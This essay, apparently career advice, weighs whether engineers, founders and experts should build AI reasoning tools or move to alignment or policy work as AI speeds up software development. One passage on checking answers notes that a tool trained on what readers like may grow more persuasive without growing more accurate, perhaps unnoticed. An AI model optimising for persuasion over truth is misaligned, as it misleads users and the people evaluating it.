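In April 2026 Forethought argued that the main obstacle to better reasoning tools had moved from weak AI models to a shortage of development effort. It expected AI to take over more of that effort, including product design and choosing what to work on, until anyone with enough computing power could buy it. The remaining constraints would be computing power, adoption and trust, and ways to check whether a tool leads people towards the truth.

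The first shift happened recently, but the second is a forecast. AI companies provide some evidence for the forecast's premise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

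METR also estimated that Anthropic's research was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns research at a company with enormous computing power, and nobody has yet watched a reasoning tool go through all of Forethought's stages.

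If the forecast is right, the people who are most useful will change too.

Funders, along with governments and AI companies, are best placed to supply the computing power that automated development needs to run agents, carry out experiments and perhaps train specialised models. Engineers can make a tool cheaper to develop, but few could pay for a project as expensive as the Bun port, which cost more than three times the largest stipend in the Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship.

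Adoption depends most on founders who can get a tool to the right users. Forethought recommends putting early versions into use even if they aren't very good, because users become familiar with them and their makers learn what needs fixing. Designers can help by making it easy to see why a tool reached its answer. Engineers can also help by building tools that keep records, which Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect when people disagree about which tools deserve trust.

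Checking an AI reasoning tool's answers mainly requires people who know the subject. Coding agents improved quickly partly because a program either works or doesn't. A reader may find a philosophical argument satisfying without understanding anything better. If developers train a tool on what readers like, it may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, perhaps without anyone noticing. If other AI models judge the answers, someone still has to check those models.

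Forethought suggests collecting examples of good human judgement now, or recording how researchers discuss their work. Such data takes human time to gather, however fast software development becomes. Subject experts have to supply the judgements, and engineers can build the systems that collect them. Some alignment researchers are also well suited to this work, because they already study how to judge AI answers that people can't easily check.

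The constraints differ by product. The middle column below follows Forethought's examples, and the last column is an inference from them about who could help most.

| Tool | Main concern | Who could help most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting system | Training data, since events reveal which forecasts were right and a good record attracts users | Engineers who can train models only on information from before a past date, so that old questions become fair tests |
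| Fact-checker | People may come to trust the wrong service | Founders and designers, with engineers to make the service open to inspection |
| Tool for philosophical or other conceptual research | Nobody has a reliable way to tell insight from persuasive writing | Subject experts and researchers who study evaluation |

### If anyone can build the tool

Faster coding doesn't by itself make reasoning tools a worse choice. If AI made every kind of work three times as productive, T, A, R and D would all triple in the test for a single builder, so the same option would still be better. For the founder whose tool nobody else would build, the earlier comparison of 6 against 1.5 would become 18 against 4.5.

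However, c, the share of the tool's value that nobody else would supply, may also fall. If other people with coding agents would now provide three-quarters of that value, the founder's 18 falls to 4.5, and the two options are equal. The objection that companies will build the tools anyway also becomes more serious, because small teams and individual experts can build them too. A forecaster who once needed a web developer might direct an agent instead. The forecaster still has to find users, but the developer's contribution has become much easier to replace.

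ChatGPT matched Elicit at extracting data from papers, which suggests that general assistants could reduce c even further. An engineer who only adds a convenient interface to a general model will probably lose any advantage with the next model or product update. One who works with experts to add knowledge that the models lack, as Elicit did for drug development, may keep an advantage longer.

However, a tool that many people could build may still not get built. When Forethought found useful applications missing in April, cheap coding agents were already available. Perhaps nobody expected to make money from these applications, or nobody with the right knowledge had thought of them. A builder who picks such a product can still have a high c, but it comes from choosing a neglected problem and persisting with it, neither of which requires great skill at writing code.

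### If early tools keep their users

The opposite conclusion is that builders should hurry. People adopt tools they trust, and wide use increases trust, so an early tool might keep its position even if it is mediocre or serves somebody's agenda. Forethought replies that some tool will be first anyway, so it might be worse if people worried about this held back.

That is a good reason for a careful builder to start early only if their tool would be better than the one that would otherwise come first. For fact-checkers, at least, it might be, because building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and subject knowledge, which Forethought expects responsible people to have more often. Once computing power can replace much of that work, less scrupulous groups will be able to build convincing fact-checkers too.

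There is little evidence that early tools keep their users. On X, outside developers had early access, but the company's own program still supplied most of the displayed notes. Elicit's continued growth since 2021 is more encouraging, but an individual researcher can switch to another assistant in minutes. A government department would find switching much harder after checking a tool's security and training its staff, but it would also take longer to adopt the tool.

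The time available therefore matters a lot. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If they are right, a team that begins in December 2026 may have only months to gain users before automated development makes rival tools cheap to build. That is enough time to release a browser extension for the public, but probably not to become a trusted adviser to several governments. If Naam is right that AI is much less capable in real work, founders have longer to build relationships and ordinary engineers remain useful for longer.

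Both conclusions can be right because they concern different people. When software is cheap to produce, an engineer who would mainly contribute code has less reason to work on AI reasoning tools. A founder who already has access to important users, and can offer them something better than they would otherwise get, has more reason to do so because those users' trust might last. Most web developers are closer to the engineer's position unless they join a team with such a founder.

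### Alignment and policy work with AI help

Coding agents may also let builders do alignment jobs they couldn't do before. A web developer who has never trained a model can ask an agent to write an experiment, explain the results and fix what breaks. This raises A, what the builder would achieve in an alignment job. But the other applicants have the same agents, so R, the replacement's contribution, rises as well. The builder gives up more by choosing reasoning tools only if agents help the builder more than the person who would otherwise get the job. They could, because someone with a machine learning background needs the explanations less.

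The agents help less with choosing a worthwhile experiment, the skill that alignment employers most lack. METR's finding about test design is relevant because much alignment research consists of designing tests for unwanted behaviour. Employers also expect to need fewer junior people for routine technical work, so AI may be opening this part of the field to builders just as its shortage of people eases.

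An engineer who can organise dozens of agents, as Sumner did, is a stronger candidate for such a job. An alignment team automating its experiments would need this skill, and OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will also work on alignment. For such an engineer, A may have risen a good deal since 2025, so choosing to work on a reasoning tool would mean giving up more than it used to. The engineer would still need colleagues who could tell whether the experiments were worth running.

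AI has probably done less to open policy work to software builders. An agent can summarise a bill or explain export controls to an engineer in an afternoon, but it can't give the engineer years of government experience, colleagues who trust their advice, or the citizenship that most US federal posts require. Clear writing may be the best way into policy work. If Goedecke is right that models still write badly and that readers skip text they recognise as AI-generated, a product manager who can explain a technical problem to officials has a skill that will stay valuable longer than coding. That skill is useful in governance as well as on reasoning tools, so it isn't a reason to choose the tools.

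No published study has followed builders who moved into alignment or policy with AI help. Builders can get some idea of their prospects by using an AI agent to reproduce a published alignment experiment. They can then propose a follow-up experiment without the agent's help and ask an experienced researcher whether it is worth running.
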